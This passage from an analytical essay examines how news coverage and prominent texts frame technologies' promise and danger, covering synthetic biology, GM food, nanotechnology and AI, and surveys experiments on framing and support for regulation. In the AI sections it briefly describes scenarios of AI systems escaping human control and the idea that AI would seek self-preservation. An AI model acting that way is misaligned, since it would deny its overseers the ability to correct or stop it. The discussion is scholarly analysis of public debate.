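The commission's report, *New Directions*, appeared that December and is the closest thing in this history to a government policy written as balanced optimism. It described possible medicines, vaccines and fuels, along with the danger that organisms might escape or that someone might misuse them. The commission chose a middle course between halting research until scientists had identified every risk and letting it proceed without limits. It called this "prudent vigilance", which meant assessing benefits and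 risks before and after projects began and as the technology spread, and limiting its use when necessary.

Most of the 18 recommendations were about procedure. The commission wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies, look for gaps in oversight and report publicly. It also called for risk assessments before anyone released synthetic organisms into the environment, and for ethics training for engineers and other researchers who would not otherwise receive it. It saw no need for new laws or agencies at that time. More than 50 environmental and civil-society groups objected that this amounted to letting the industry regulate itself.

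In October 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance on how companies that make DNA to order should screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2013 the National Institutes of Health extended its laboratory safety guidelines, which apply to institutions that receive its funding, to cover synthetic DNA. The White House ordered a review of the Coordinated Framework in 2015 and published an updated version in January 2017, which clarified the agencies' roles but kept the 1986 approach.

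Critics could reasonably cite this as a case of balanced optimism leading to weak oversight. But political conditions may explain both the hopeful report and the weak rules. The United States already regulated biotechnology lightly, and the commission may have recommended modest steps because its members knew that Congress and the agencies would accept little more. The report may even have increased oversight, since it gave officials procedures to follow.

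If the report weakened oversight, it probably did so by persuading officials rather than by calming the public. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about synthetic biology, and in Hart's 2010 poll a majority preferred federal regulation to voluntary guidelines.

### The warning against mirror life

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues took a very different approach to another branch of synthetic biology in a *Science* paper on mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each main type. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread widely because viruses and other natural predators could not easily attack them.

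The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria thought that nobody could build them for at least a decade. They still recommended that scientists not try and that funders not support the attempt, unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. This was not balanced optimism, because they didn't think safeguards could make the benefits worth the risk. They did want work on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines, to continue.

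Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells, including Adamala, who gave up that research. This made the warning unusually credible, for much the same reason that an enthusiast's admission of danger may be. The warning also came with a 299-page technical report that other scientists could check.

The early responses came from scientists and advisory bodies, not legislatures. Researchers discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. They held further conferences in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. By then, much of the disagreement was about the stage at which restrictions should begin. Some scientists wanted to restrict earlier steps, such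 as building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, while others feared this would block useful research.

In under a year, a warning without a hopeful framing had moved the discussion towards a prohibition, which was never the aim of "prudent vigilance". But mirror bacteria were also easier to give up than synthetic biology, because nobody was selling them, few careers depended on them, and most of their expected benefits were available by other means. Synthetic biology already had companies, investors and government funding in 2010, so a similar warning against the whole field would probably have met far more resistance.

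### Other explanations for strict and weak rules

The table sets out how the coverage, opinion and rules line up.

| Technology and place | Presentation | Public opinion | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food, United States | Sparse and favourable at first; mostly technical | Little concern, but 81% wanted labels in 1999 | Light framework, 1986; disclosure law, 2016 |
| GM food, Europe | Favourable in Britain until 1996, then hostile | Opposition already common in several countries by 1995; rose in Britain after 1996 | Strict directive, 1990; moratorium, 1998–2004; partial relaxation, 2026 |
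| Nanotechnology, United States | Sparse and mostly favourable | Mainly favourable | Research Act, 2003; federal reporting rule, 2017 |
| Nanotechnology, Europe | Official report combined optimism with specific rules, 2004 | Not compared here | Cosmetics law, 2009; labels from 2013 |
| Synthetic biology, United States | "Prudent vigilance", 2010 | Divided, with a majority for federal regulation in 2010 | Wider laboratory guidelines, 2013; updated framework, 2017 |

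The United States had both favourable news coverage and light rules, but its biotechnology rules were light before most of the coverage appeared. Britain tightened its rules after two decades of fairly positive coverage. Explanations other than news coverage fit at least some of the cases better.

Trust is the most common explanation for Europe's stricter approach to GM food. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* argues that the BSE failure made Europeans wary of official reassurance just as GM food arrived. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* adds the scandals over blood transfusions contaminated with HIV. The blood scandals are a less convincing explanation, since the United States had contaminated blood too. BSE came too late to explain the 1990 directive or the 1995 survey, though it may well explain why British opinion changed so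 quickly.

Survey evidence on trust is mixed. *Is biotechnology (more) acceptable when it enables a reduction in phytosanitary treatments?* cites research that attributes differences between countries to a "trust gap". *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that people on both sides of the Atlantic rank institutions similarly, trusting scientists and doctors most and industry much less. The two findings are compatible, because Europeans could rank institutions in the same order as Americans while trusting some of them less.

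Besides distrust, people might reject a reassuring message because they see no benefit in the technology. Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) argue in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* that this was the main reason many Europeans rejected GM food. The early crops saved farmers money but gave shoppers little they could notice. Hearing that the risks are manageable doesn't give people a reason to want a product they see no benefit in.

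Trade interests explain less of Europe's restrictions on GM crops than one might expect. The restrictions hurt American exporters, whose share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999. But European farmers gained little, because they grew hardly any soya and more expensive imports raised the cost of feeding their animals. The French government, which usually protects farmers, initially supported GM maize. European biotechnology companies also opposed the restrictions, but their industry was smaller than America's and so probably had less political influence. Just Food cites estimates of 39,000 employees in EU biotechnology companies, compared with 153,000 in American ones.

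Existing law could explain the difference between the United States and Europe, and it fits the dates. The United States decided in 1986 that the method of production didn't matter, so anyone who later wanted special rules for GM food had to overturn a settled policy. In Europe, the 1990 directive gave opponents a procedure for blocking approvals, and any national government could use it. Existing law may also have helped Europeans secure nanomaterial labels, since EU cosmetics law already regulated ingredients in detail. But law can't be the whole explanation, because someone had to choose those laws, and the EU approved several GM crops under its directive before 1998.

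Visible harm can force a government to act, but none of the three technologies had caused a disaster comparable to BSE. The harm that influenced British opinion had come from beef. In the nearest American example, several people reported allergic reactions to StarLink maize, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no evidence that the maize had caused them. Priest and Greenhalgh suggest that people were calm about nanotechnology partly because nothing very bad had happened yet.

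Low attention fits the American cases well. It helps explain why Americans went years without the labels a large majority wanted, and why nanotechnology and synthetic biology produced so little pressure for rules. Choices (2005) found that national newspapers gave farm biotechnology quite limited coverage in 2001 and 2002, soon after StarLink. But low attention partly results from the other causes, since a harmful accident, a political dispute or a distrusted regulator would give reporters more to write about. Hopeful coverage might also keep attention low by making a subject seem settled, although frame scores can't show whether it did.

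### What three cases can show about cause

Britain's experience with GM food is a counterexample to the claim that favourable coverage always produces weak oversight. It doesn't rule out that favourable coverage makes weak oversight more likely. The technologies and places are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate the effect of the coverage's tone from the effects of trust, law, industry and luck.

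The cases also influenced one another. Priest and Greenhalgh think the backlash against GM food was one reason governments consulted the public early about nanotechnology. Officials and companies had learned to expect trouble and may have chosen more balanced messages as a result. Nanotechnology is therefore not an independent test of the effects of such messages.

Stronger evidence that balanced-optimism messages weaken regulation by calming people would show that concern falls after people read them, that fewer people then contact politicians, and that officials cite the lack of pressure when they decide not to act. Records from Britain in 1999 do show hostile coverage and public concern followed by a change in policy, but no comparable record links balanced-optimism messages to weaker rules for any of these technologies.

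The two official reports suggest that a report's recommendations may matter more than its tone. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering proposed that a committee check particular ingredients and that companies label them. Legislators could write these measures into law, and campaigners could ask for them specifically. The American bioethics commission mainly asked agencies to coordinate and keep watching. An agency can claim to be doing that while changing little, and outsiders have trouble disproving the claim.

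## How news and popular commentary present AI's promise and danger

Researchers who study AI news, like those who studied coverage of GM food and nanotechnology, have mostly scored how positive an article is or listed the dangers it mentions. Few record whether an article contains both promise and danger, and none of the studies below records whether it goes on to call the dangers manageable, so how common balanced optimism is in the news has to be inferred. The essays and books that journalists quote are easier to classify, because a reader can see where the author brings up the danger and what they conclude.

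### How often one article mentions both

The most direct count, now seven years old, comes from *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), which sampled 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. About 25 percent mentioned both risks and benefits, 24 percent only benefits, 22 percent only risks and 29 percent neither. Roughly a third of the articles that mentioned either mentioned both.

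The balance of benefits and risks varied with the topic. Of 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Of 34 articles mainly about threats from AI, half also mentioned benefits. Overall, 195 articles in this breakdown mentioned benefits and 188 mentioned risks.

Some coverage mixed benefits and risks only superficially. Articles often mentioned privacy or misuse in the headline, introduction or last paragraph without discussing it further. Journalists wrote more specifically about misuse, job losses and privacy than about any benefit, but they stayed vague about runaway AI and threats to human existence. If Cobb's result for vague dangers holds for AI, these vague mentions may have worried few readers.

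The 99 mixed articles could be even-handed, hopeful or alarming overall. Chuan and colleagues also coded each article's general tone as positive, negative or mixed, but a mixed tone doesn't show what an article concludes overall either.

Earlier work is useful mainly as history. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 New York Times paragraphs from 1986 to 2016 that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The workers rated paragraphs on a single scale from pessimism to optimism, so an article with one optimistic paragraph and one pessimistic paragraph could get the same middle score as an article that expressed no opinion.

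*Contending Frames*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that threat frames predominated early in American coverage of AI during the 2010s. An "Economic Gold Rush" frame, which the articles often linked to large technology companies, peaked later.

### After ChatGPT

News coverage of AI grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share with at least one expression of danger, such as a warning, a weapon or a crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

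Part of that rise may have come from articles mentioning AI more often after the launch (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8). The software examined only sentences that mentioned AI, so more mentions gave it more text in which to find expressions of danger. But those expressions also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of everything the software labelled, and longer discussions of AI can't explain that increase.

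Two annotators then read 400 of the sentences that mentioned danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In the rest, AI was protecting someone, or the sentence was neutral or gave dangers and benefits equal weight. Much of the change came from sentences about fraud and abuse, and from sentences about unspecified "AI risks", whose share roughly doubled to about 30 percent. Because the annotators judged each sentence in isolation, they could not see whether the next one offered reassurance.

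Later studies disagree about the overall tone. In *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed 55 studies and found that coverage was mostly positive, speculative and focused on economics, but grew more critical as people began to use the technology. The media-monitoring company Carma rated 57 percent of 12,000 articles from 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

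Elite newspapers look more sceptical. *Disappointment or hype?* describes the tone of three prominent American dailies as mainly cautious. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports a similar result for coverage from 2020 to 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo.

These findings are compatible, because short items about product launches and long New York Times features are different kinds of writing for different readers. Framing also varies by subject. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied 21,773 items about language models in health, drawn from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Discussion was generally positive and became more so over two years. When people mentioned risks, they usually meant inaccurate information. Posts on TikTok and Reddit were less likely than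 professional articles to mention risks. Someone who hears about AI mainly through short videos may see less mixed framing than a newspaper reader.

Who gets quoted also affects the tone. In the three American dailies, articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Carma found that chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive. If sources shape tone in this way, an article can become more hopeful without its author choosing a hopeful frame, because the people who agreed to comment had something to sell.

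### The cautious North American press

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) came closest to measuring what articles conclude. It covers 12,924 articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were on other subjects, for comparison. Piper and Pearman used two language models to state the moral of each article in one sentence and pick out two or three keywords from it.

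The morals of North American articles featured scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed more than those from elsewhere, and progress, prosperity and cooperation less. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. A 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues also found North American coverage relatively negative.

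The adjustment is somewhat suspect because holding negativity constant removes some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure. An article about an AI system that ruins someone's life is negative because of its subject. The comparison articles are better evidence. In North America, the estimated probability of a negative article was 33.1 percent for AI and 40.8 percent for other subjects. Both figures were far above those for the other regions, where the probability for AI articles ranged from 12.8 to 14.7 percent. North American journalists seem to have covered AI less negatively than other subjects, but more negatively than journalists elsewhere did.

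This method could easily misclassify balanced optimism as caution. Piper and Pearman counted a moral as cautionary if any of its keywords belonged to a group centred on risk, responsibility, ethics, regulation and harm. "AI will bring prosperity if governments regulate it responsibly" would probably qualify. Some of the caution in North American news may therefore be conditional optimism, but the published percentages can't be used to work out how much.

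### How often loss of control appears

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that few news articles reporting harms from AI mentioned existential risks such as misalignment. The researchers searched 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the 16,312 that reported harms and sort those harms by type. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of these articles. Existential risks, which included extinction, misalignment and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24 percent, or about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3 percent of all the articles searched.

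*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, gives a figure nearly three times as high from a similar collection. It reports that 20.0 percent of American articles that reported harms mentioned "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The figures differ largely because the categories are defined differently. This one includes systems with dangerous capabilities, but also chatbots whose guardrails break easily. A reader who learns that a chatbot gave a rude answer learns something about AI safety in this broad sense, but very little about whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

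In both studies, the researchers could read only articles that were free online, about a quarter of those they had identified in the larger study and fewer in the other. The software also sorted some harms wrongly, so small differences between categories mean little. But the gap between 7 and 50 percent is too large to come from such errors.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent). In the American sample, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI safety as a matter of extinction or losing control of civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails. Under cultural cognition theory, we would expect egalitarians to take technological dangers more seriously, so this is another case, like synthetic biology, in which the usual political divide over technological risk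 doesn't fully apply. However, these figures describe coverage and don't measure what readers believe.

The share of New York Times articles on AI that mention losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, although Fast and Horvitz found only 231 such mentions in 30 years. None of these counts covers the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the proportions considerably.

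### Four narratives, and a missing one

Counting dangers one by one leaves out the stories that connect them. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, distinguish four:

- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results.
- **Effective accelerationism:** the benefits of rapid development far outweigh the risks, and existential risk is close to zero.
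- **Immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, unfairness and environmental damage deserve attention now, and speculation about extinction distracts from them.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should address existential and immediate risks together.

The last of the four names, "balanced risks," is easy to confuse with balanced optimism. It refers to weighing one class of danger against another, and someone could hold this view while expecting no benefits from AI. None of the four categories covers balanced optimism, which weighs danger against promise. A researcher who used the typology to count articles would have to force Gates's 2023 sentence into a category that doesn't fit.

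Other classifications leave a similar gap. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos by people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and critics of its present harms. One point of comparison is how much power each group thinks humans have to manage the risks, which is what a hopeful conclusion is about. But people who write manifestos tend to hold firm positions, so manifestos are a poor source of hedged ones.

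Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. They treat narratives about AI as positions in wider debates, including whether to slow or speed up AI development. They also note that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar frames. Readers may therefore take a balanced-optimism article as support for one side, depending on which half is familiar to them.

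### Five influential texts

Some of the most discussed writing on AI comes from people who build it or want to stop others from building it. Amodei published two long essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 and *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, like electricity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the much shorter *The Gentle Singularity* that June. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities.

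| Text | Where danger appears | Verdict | Oversight requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Mainly in the opening and in a section on governments | A radically better future is possible but not guaranteed | Little on rules for companies; democracies should limit rivals' access to chips |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | In a long section, after the case for gradual change | Familiar methods can handle most dangers; catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Resilience, better evidence and incident reporting; no attempt to restrict AI to a few hands |
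| *The Gentle Singularity* | Briefly, mostly near the end | Life will improve greatly if developers solve alignment and access is wide | A public conversation about broad limits |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Throughout, from the title onwards | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone | An international halt, with monitoring of advanced chips |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Throughout, in five categories | Decisive and careful action can overcome the risks | Transparency laws first, stricter rules if evidence of danger grows; export controls on chips |

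*The Adolescence of Technology* is the clearest case of balanced optimism. Amodei spends most of it on dangers, including AI systems that turn against people, and proposes a defence against each. He also argues that stopping or substantially slowing the technology isn't workable. Calling a danger manageable can build support for measures to manage it, but it can also lead readers to rule out a halt. An experimenter who asked readers only about "regulation" might miss the second effect.

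Amodei's earlier essay gives more weight to AI's promise than to its danger, the reverse of his second. He explains that he concentrates on risks because they stand between people and a good future, then devotes nearly all the rest of the essay to health, poverty, peace and work. The two essays are consistent, but a content analyst would probably score the earlier one as positive and the second as negative. A journalist can make Amodei look like an enthusiast or a prophet of doom by quoting a paragraph from either. Fortune's headline on the second essay used the phrase "will test" humanity to convey the danger of AI, but omitted Amodei's verdict.

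Altman mentions alignment by name, which few news articles do. He presents solving the alignment problem as the first step of a plan, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The essay doesn't explain how anyone would know that the problem had been solved, or what should happen if it hadn't been. A reader could finish it aware of the problem but assuming it is a routine engineering task, so the essay might increase attention to alignment while reducing concern about it.

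Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different kind of reassurance. They dispute that AI will soon act as a powerful agent outside human control, and they expect slow adoption to give institutions time to adapt. They still take accidents, misuse and growing inequality seriously, but they think tight restrictions on who may develop AI would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Their argument is compatible with safeguards against fraud but probably not with requiring a licence to train large models, so whether it amounts to less oversight or a different kind depends on which risks one fears.

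Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI's benefits, but as part of the danger. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more money, except the top one, which kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. The book ends with things that governments and readers can do, so it isn't fatalistic. In the terms of fear-appeal research, it combines a severe threat with a recommended action, though readers may not believe that rival governments would ever agree to that action.

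In these five texts, the strength of the oversight requested is more closely related to the emphasis on danger than to the order of the argument. Amodei's second essay also combines hope with demands for rules. Five texts chosen for their fame can't establish a general pattern, and all the authors had views on regulation before they decided how much danger to describe.

### The dispute over hedging

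Yudkowsky and Soares think careful phrasing has delayed the world's response to AI risk. They criticise experts and officials who tone down their views to avoid sounding alarmist. A scientist who thinks there is a substantial chance that everyone will die misleads people about her view if she says only that "there are risks as well as benefits". The statement is true, but listeners reasonably assume that someone who expected a catastrophe would say so.

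That objection applies to people who hedge more than they believe, but has less force against those who really are torn. The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who spent time among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that many of them are both excited and worried. A text about danger alone would misrepresent those researchers' views.

A second complaint is that hedging serves companies, but its two versions are hard to reconcile. Gates accuses technology companies of playing down AI's threats, while Avila, in a dissertation at the London School of Economics, argues that OpenAI plays up some of them. She says the company presents AI as both the answer to humanity's greatest problems and a possible catastrophe, which may draw regulators' attention towards speculative future risks and away from today's bias, disinformation and economic disruption.

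Both could be right if companies emphasize distant dangers and play down present ones. Distant dangers make a product sound powerful, and admitting them does a company little harm. But a sincere person would write the same words, so readers can't tell the motive from the text alone. A better clue is whether the author accepts a rule that would soon bind his own company. Altman's call for a conversation fails this test because it binds nobody. Amodei's support for transparency laws partly passes, though such laws are much less restrictive than licensing or a halt, and a company that already publishes safety reports loses little by them.

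According to the Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi and his co-authors suggest that AI narratives may reflect political, social and moral interests as well as commercial ones. An institute that campaigns for a halt to AI development has its own reasons to stress the risk of extinction, and critics who focus on AI's present harms have reasons to call that risk a distraction.

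Defenders of balance also say that it keeps people listening. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, argues in *AI and the power of narratives* that stories in which AI either saves or ends the world leave people afraid, uncritical and powerless. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both undermine effective governance.

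Neither offers evidence about readers, and Sanguinetti found few studies connecting AI coverage to public perception. Tannenbaum's meta-analysis of fear appeals counts against the strong form of the JRF argument, since frightening messages still worked without reassurance, though less well. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously, but in its paper's subtitle it calls for less focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Someone who followed that moderate advice could write a balanced article about AI without mentioning the possibility of losing control of it.

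### False balance

An article can also mislead by giving two sides equal space when experts are not equally divided. This is called false balance, and the standard example is coverage of climate change. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported on a sample of articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. They found that 53 percent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing the warming and the view that natural changes were. During those years, scientists increasingly agreed that humans were the cause.

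Experiments suggest that articles giving opposing experts equal space distort what people believe about expert opinion. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) showed Americans a news article that gave a climate contrarian the same voice as mainstream scientists. Readers' estimates of the scientific consensus fell, most of all among supporters of free markets. Derek Koehler (2016) found a similar effect even when people were told exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel agreed and issues on which it was split.

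Whether the charge fits AI coverage depends on what an article is balancing. Promise and danger are compatible, and most AI researchers seem to believe in both. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists likewise gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Reporting that AI could be wonderful or catastrophic therefore reflects expert opinion quite well, but giving each possibility equal space would suggest even odds, and the typical respondent was more optimistic than that.

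An article that quotes one expert who fears catastrophe and another who doesn't can misrepresent how expert opinion is divided, depending on the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience in AI. He found that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Quoting one person from each side would make the minority view on the first statement look as common as the majority view, but would roughly reflect the split on the second.

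The choice of experts can mislead even when the number on each side is fair. To show how far opinions range, Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A reporter who quoted only these two would leave out the large group in between. About 40 percent of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median estimate in one version of the question was 5 percent, a risk that few people would consider either certain doom or negligible.

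These surveys are weaker guides than the climate consensus. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, and those who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. He also recruited some safety researchers through a fellowship, though academics and industry staff agreed on average that researchers should be concerned. Both surveys predate 2026, and Field warns that results from a few years ago may no longer hold.

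It is also unclear whose opinion should count. In Field's sample, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may not have considered the arguments, or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read them. A count of AI researchers' opinions is a poor substitute for evidence, because they are forecasting systems that nobody has built yet, whereas climate scientists have a century of temperature records. A reporter could still publish the count, as long as she didn't follow it with two quotations that undermine it.

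## Experiments on AI messages and support for regulation

At least three experiments have shown people messages that describe both the promise and the danger of AI. In two of them, researchers asked mainly how people felt about AI, and those who saw both sides answered much like those who saw neither. In the third, researchers asked whether politicians should intervene, and people who had read a mixed statement were more likely to say yes. None of the three mixed messages ended with a hopeful conclusion, so the experiments provide evidence about even-handed or nearly even-handed messages.

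### Seeing both sides

Bingaman and colleagues ran their survey from 17 to 27 March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and everyone outside the control group also read a sentence on progress, a sentence on danger, or both. The researchers averaged the answers on developing, funding and banning AI into a score from 0 to 4, reversing the answers on a ban so that higher scores mean more support for AI.

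| Frame | People | Average support | Difference from no frame (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 | |
| Progress | 504 | 2.59 | +0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) |

The intervals are approximate because they ignore the survey's weighting. For people who read both sentences, the standard error of the difference is √(0.86²/473 + 0.93²/469), or about 0.058, where 0.86 and 0.93 are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.05, from −0.06 to 0.16, and covers the true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

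The interval is consistent with the two frames cancelling each other out, as the weighted-sum model of attitudes predicts for frames of equal strength. But it also includes +0.09, the estimated effect of the progress sentence alone. People may have responded to the good news and ignored the bad, and the survey was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

It is also possible that the two sentences had little effect together because each has little effect alone, rather than because they cancelled each other out. Neither clearly changed opinion when people read it alone, and only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant.

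The average can also stay flat when groups move in opposite directions, as happened in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. A large split would usually make answers more spread out, but they were slightly less spread out among people who read both sentences (a standard deviation of 0.86) than among those who saw no frame (0.93). This is weak evidence against a large split, since the difference could be chance.

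One comparison gives weak evidence that good news softens the effect of bad news. People who read both sentences scored 0.14 higher than those who read only about danger, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.25. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for making six comparisons among the four groups.

Support also varied with the pictures shown. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the progress sentence beside images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the Pandora's box sentence beside menacing film AIs from the Terminator and Avengers series. That gap is more than twice the average gap between the two sentences, so an editor's choice of photograph could plausibly matter as much as a writer's last line.

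In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators from 8 to 18 December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. They showed most respondents one of four real tweets. In the favourable one, the founder of an AI image company insisted that AI art was real art. Two others reported that artists were worried or furious. The mixed one, from the New York Times, was about an AI-made picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. It mentioned both the artists who accused the winner of cheating and his reply that he had broken no rules.

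On a scale from 0 to 4, people who saw the mixed tweet scored 0.08 lower on support for AI art than people who saw no tweet. The interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.10, so again there is no clear difference. But the mixed-tweet group scored 0.31 lower than people who saw the favourable tweet, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

Cancellation is a better explanation here than in the 2020 survey, because some of the one-sided tweets changed opinion. The favourable tweet raised support by 0.23, and the worried artist's tweet lowered it by 0.28. However, the tweets differed in their pictures and authors, and the one about a quarrel over a prize didn't simply combine the founder's enthusiasm with the artist's fear. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which feature of a tweet had the effect.

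A writer could report that mentioning objections to a technology lowers support for it, if the comparison is with praise alone, or that it doesn't, if the comparison is with no message. The same problem would arise in reporting the effects of balanced optimism.

Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents whether image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. The mixed tweet had no visible effect on these beliefs (0.01), and the favourable tweet didn't clearly reduce them, though it made people like AI art more. Across the whole sample, support for AI art was almost unrelated to these worries (correlation of −0.05), and many respondents seem to have liked AI art while expecting it to harm artists. This is hard to reconcile with the affect heuristic, under which people who like a technology should see less harm in it.

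### A politician who promises both

The third experiment comes closest to balanced optimism, and it did include questions about policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Some read no statement, and the others read three paragraphs about automation and AI attributed to an invented politician.

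The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects, and promised to promote the technology and protect workers from it.

The politician in the balanced statement therefore promises to protect workers, which implies that protection would do some good, but never concludes that people could have the benefits if the government managed the dangers.

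Among people who read no statement, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The share was 4.0 percentage points higher among readers of the balanced statement, 6.7 points higher among readers of the pessimistic one, and 2.6 points lower among readers of the optimistic one.

Someone who wants politicians to act on AI may want subsidies rather than oversight. Readers of the balanced statement were 3.6 points more likely than the control group to choose tax credits for innovation from a list of policies. But they were also 5.5 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer, so some of the extra demand for intervention was probably for job protection.

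On questions about particular policies, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, a category that included stronger regulation of AI and social media. The increases were similar in size, and the statistical evidence for them was borderline. Perhaps reading about AI in any tone makes people endorse more of the policies on a list. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention in general but, if anything, increased support for one kind of restriction, so its apparent effect depends on which question is asked.

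Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. That share was 3.5 percentage points lower after the balanced statement and 3 points lower after the optimistic one. There was no clear change after the pessimistic statement.

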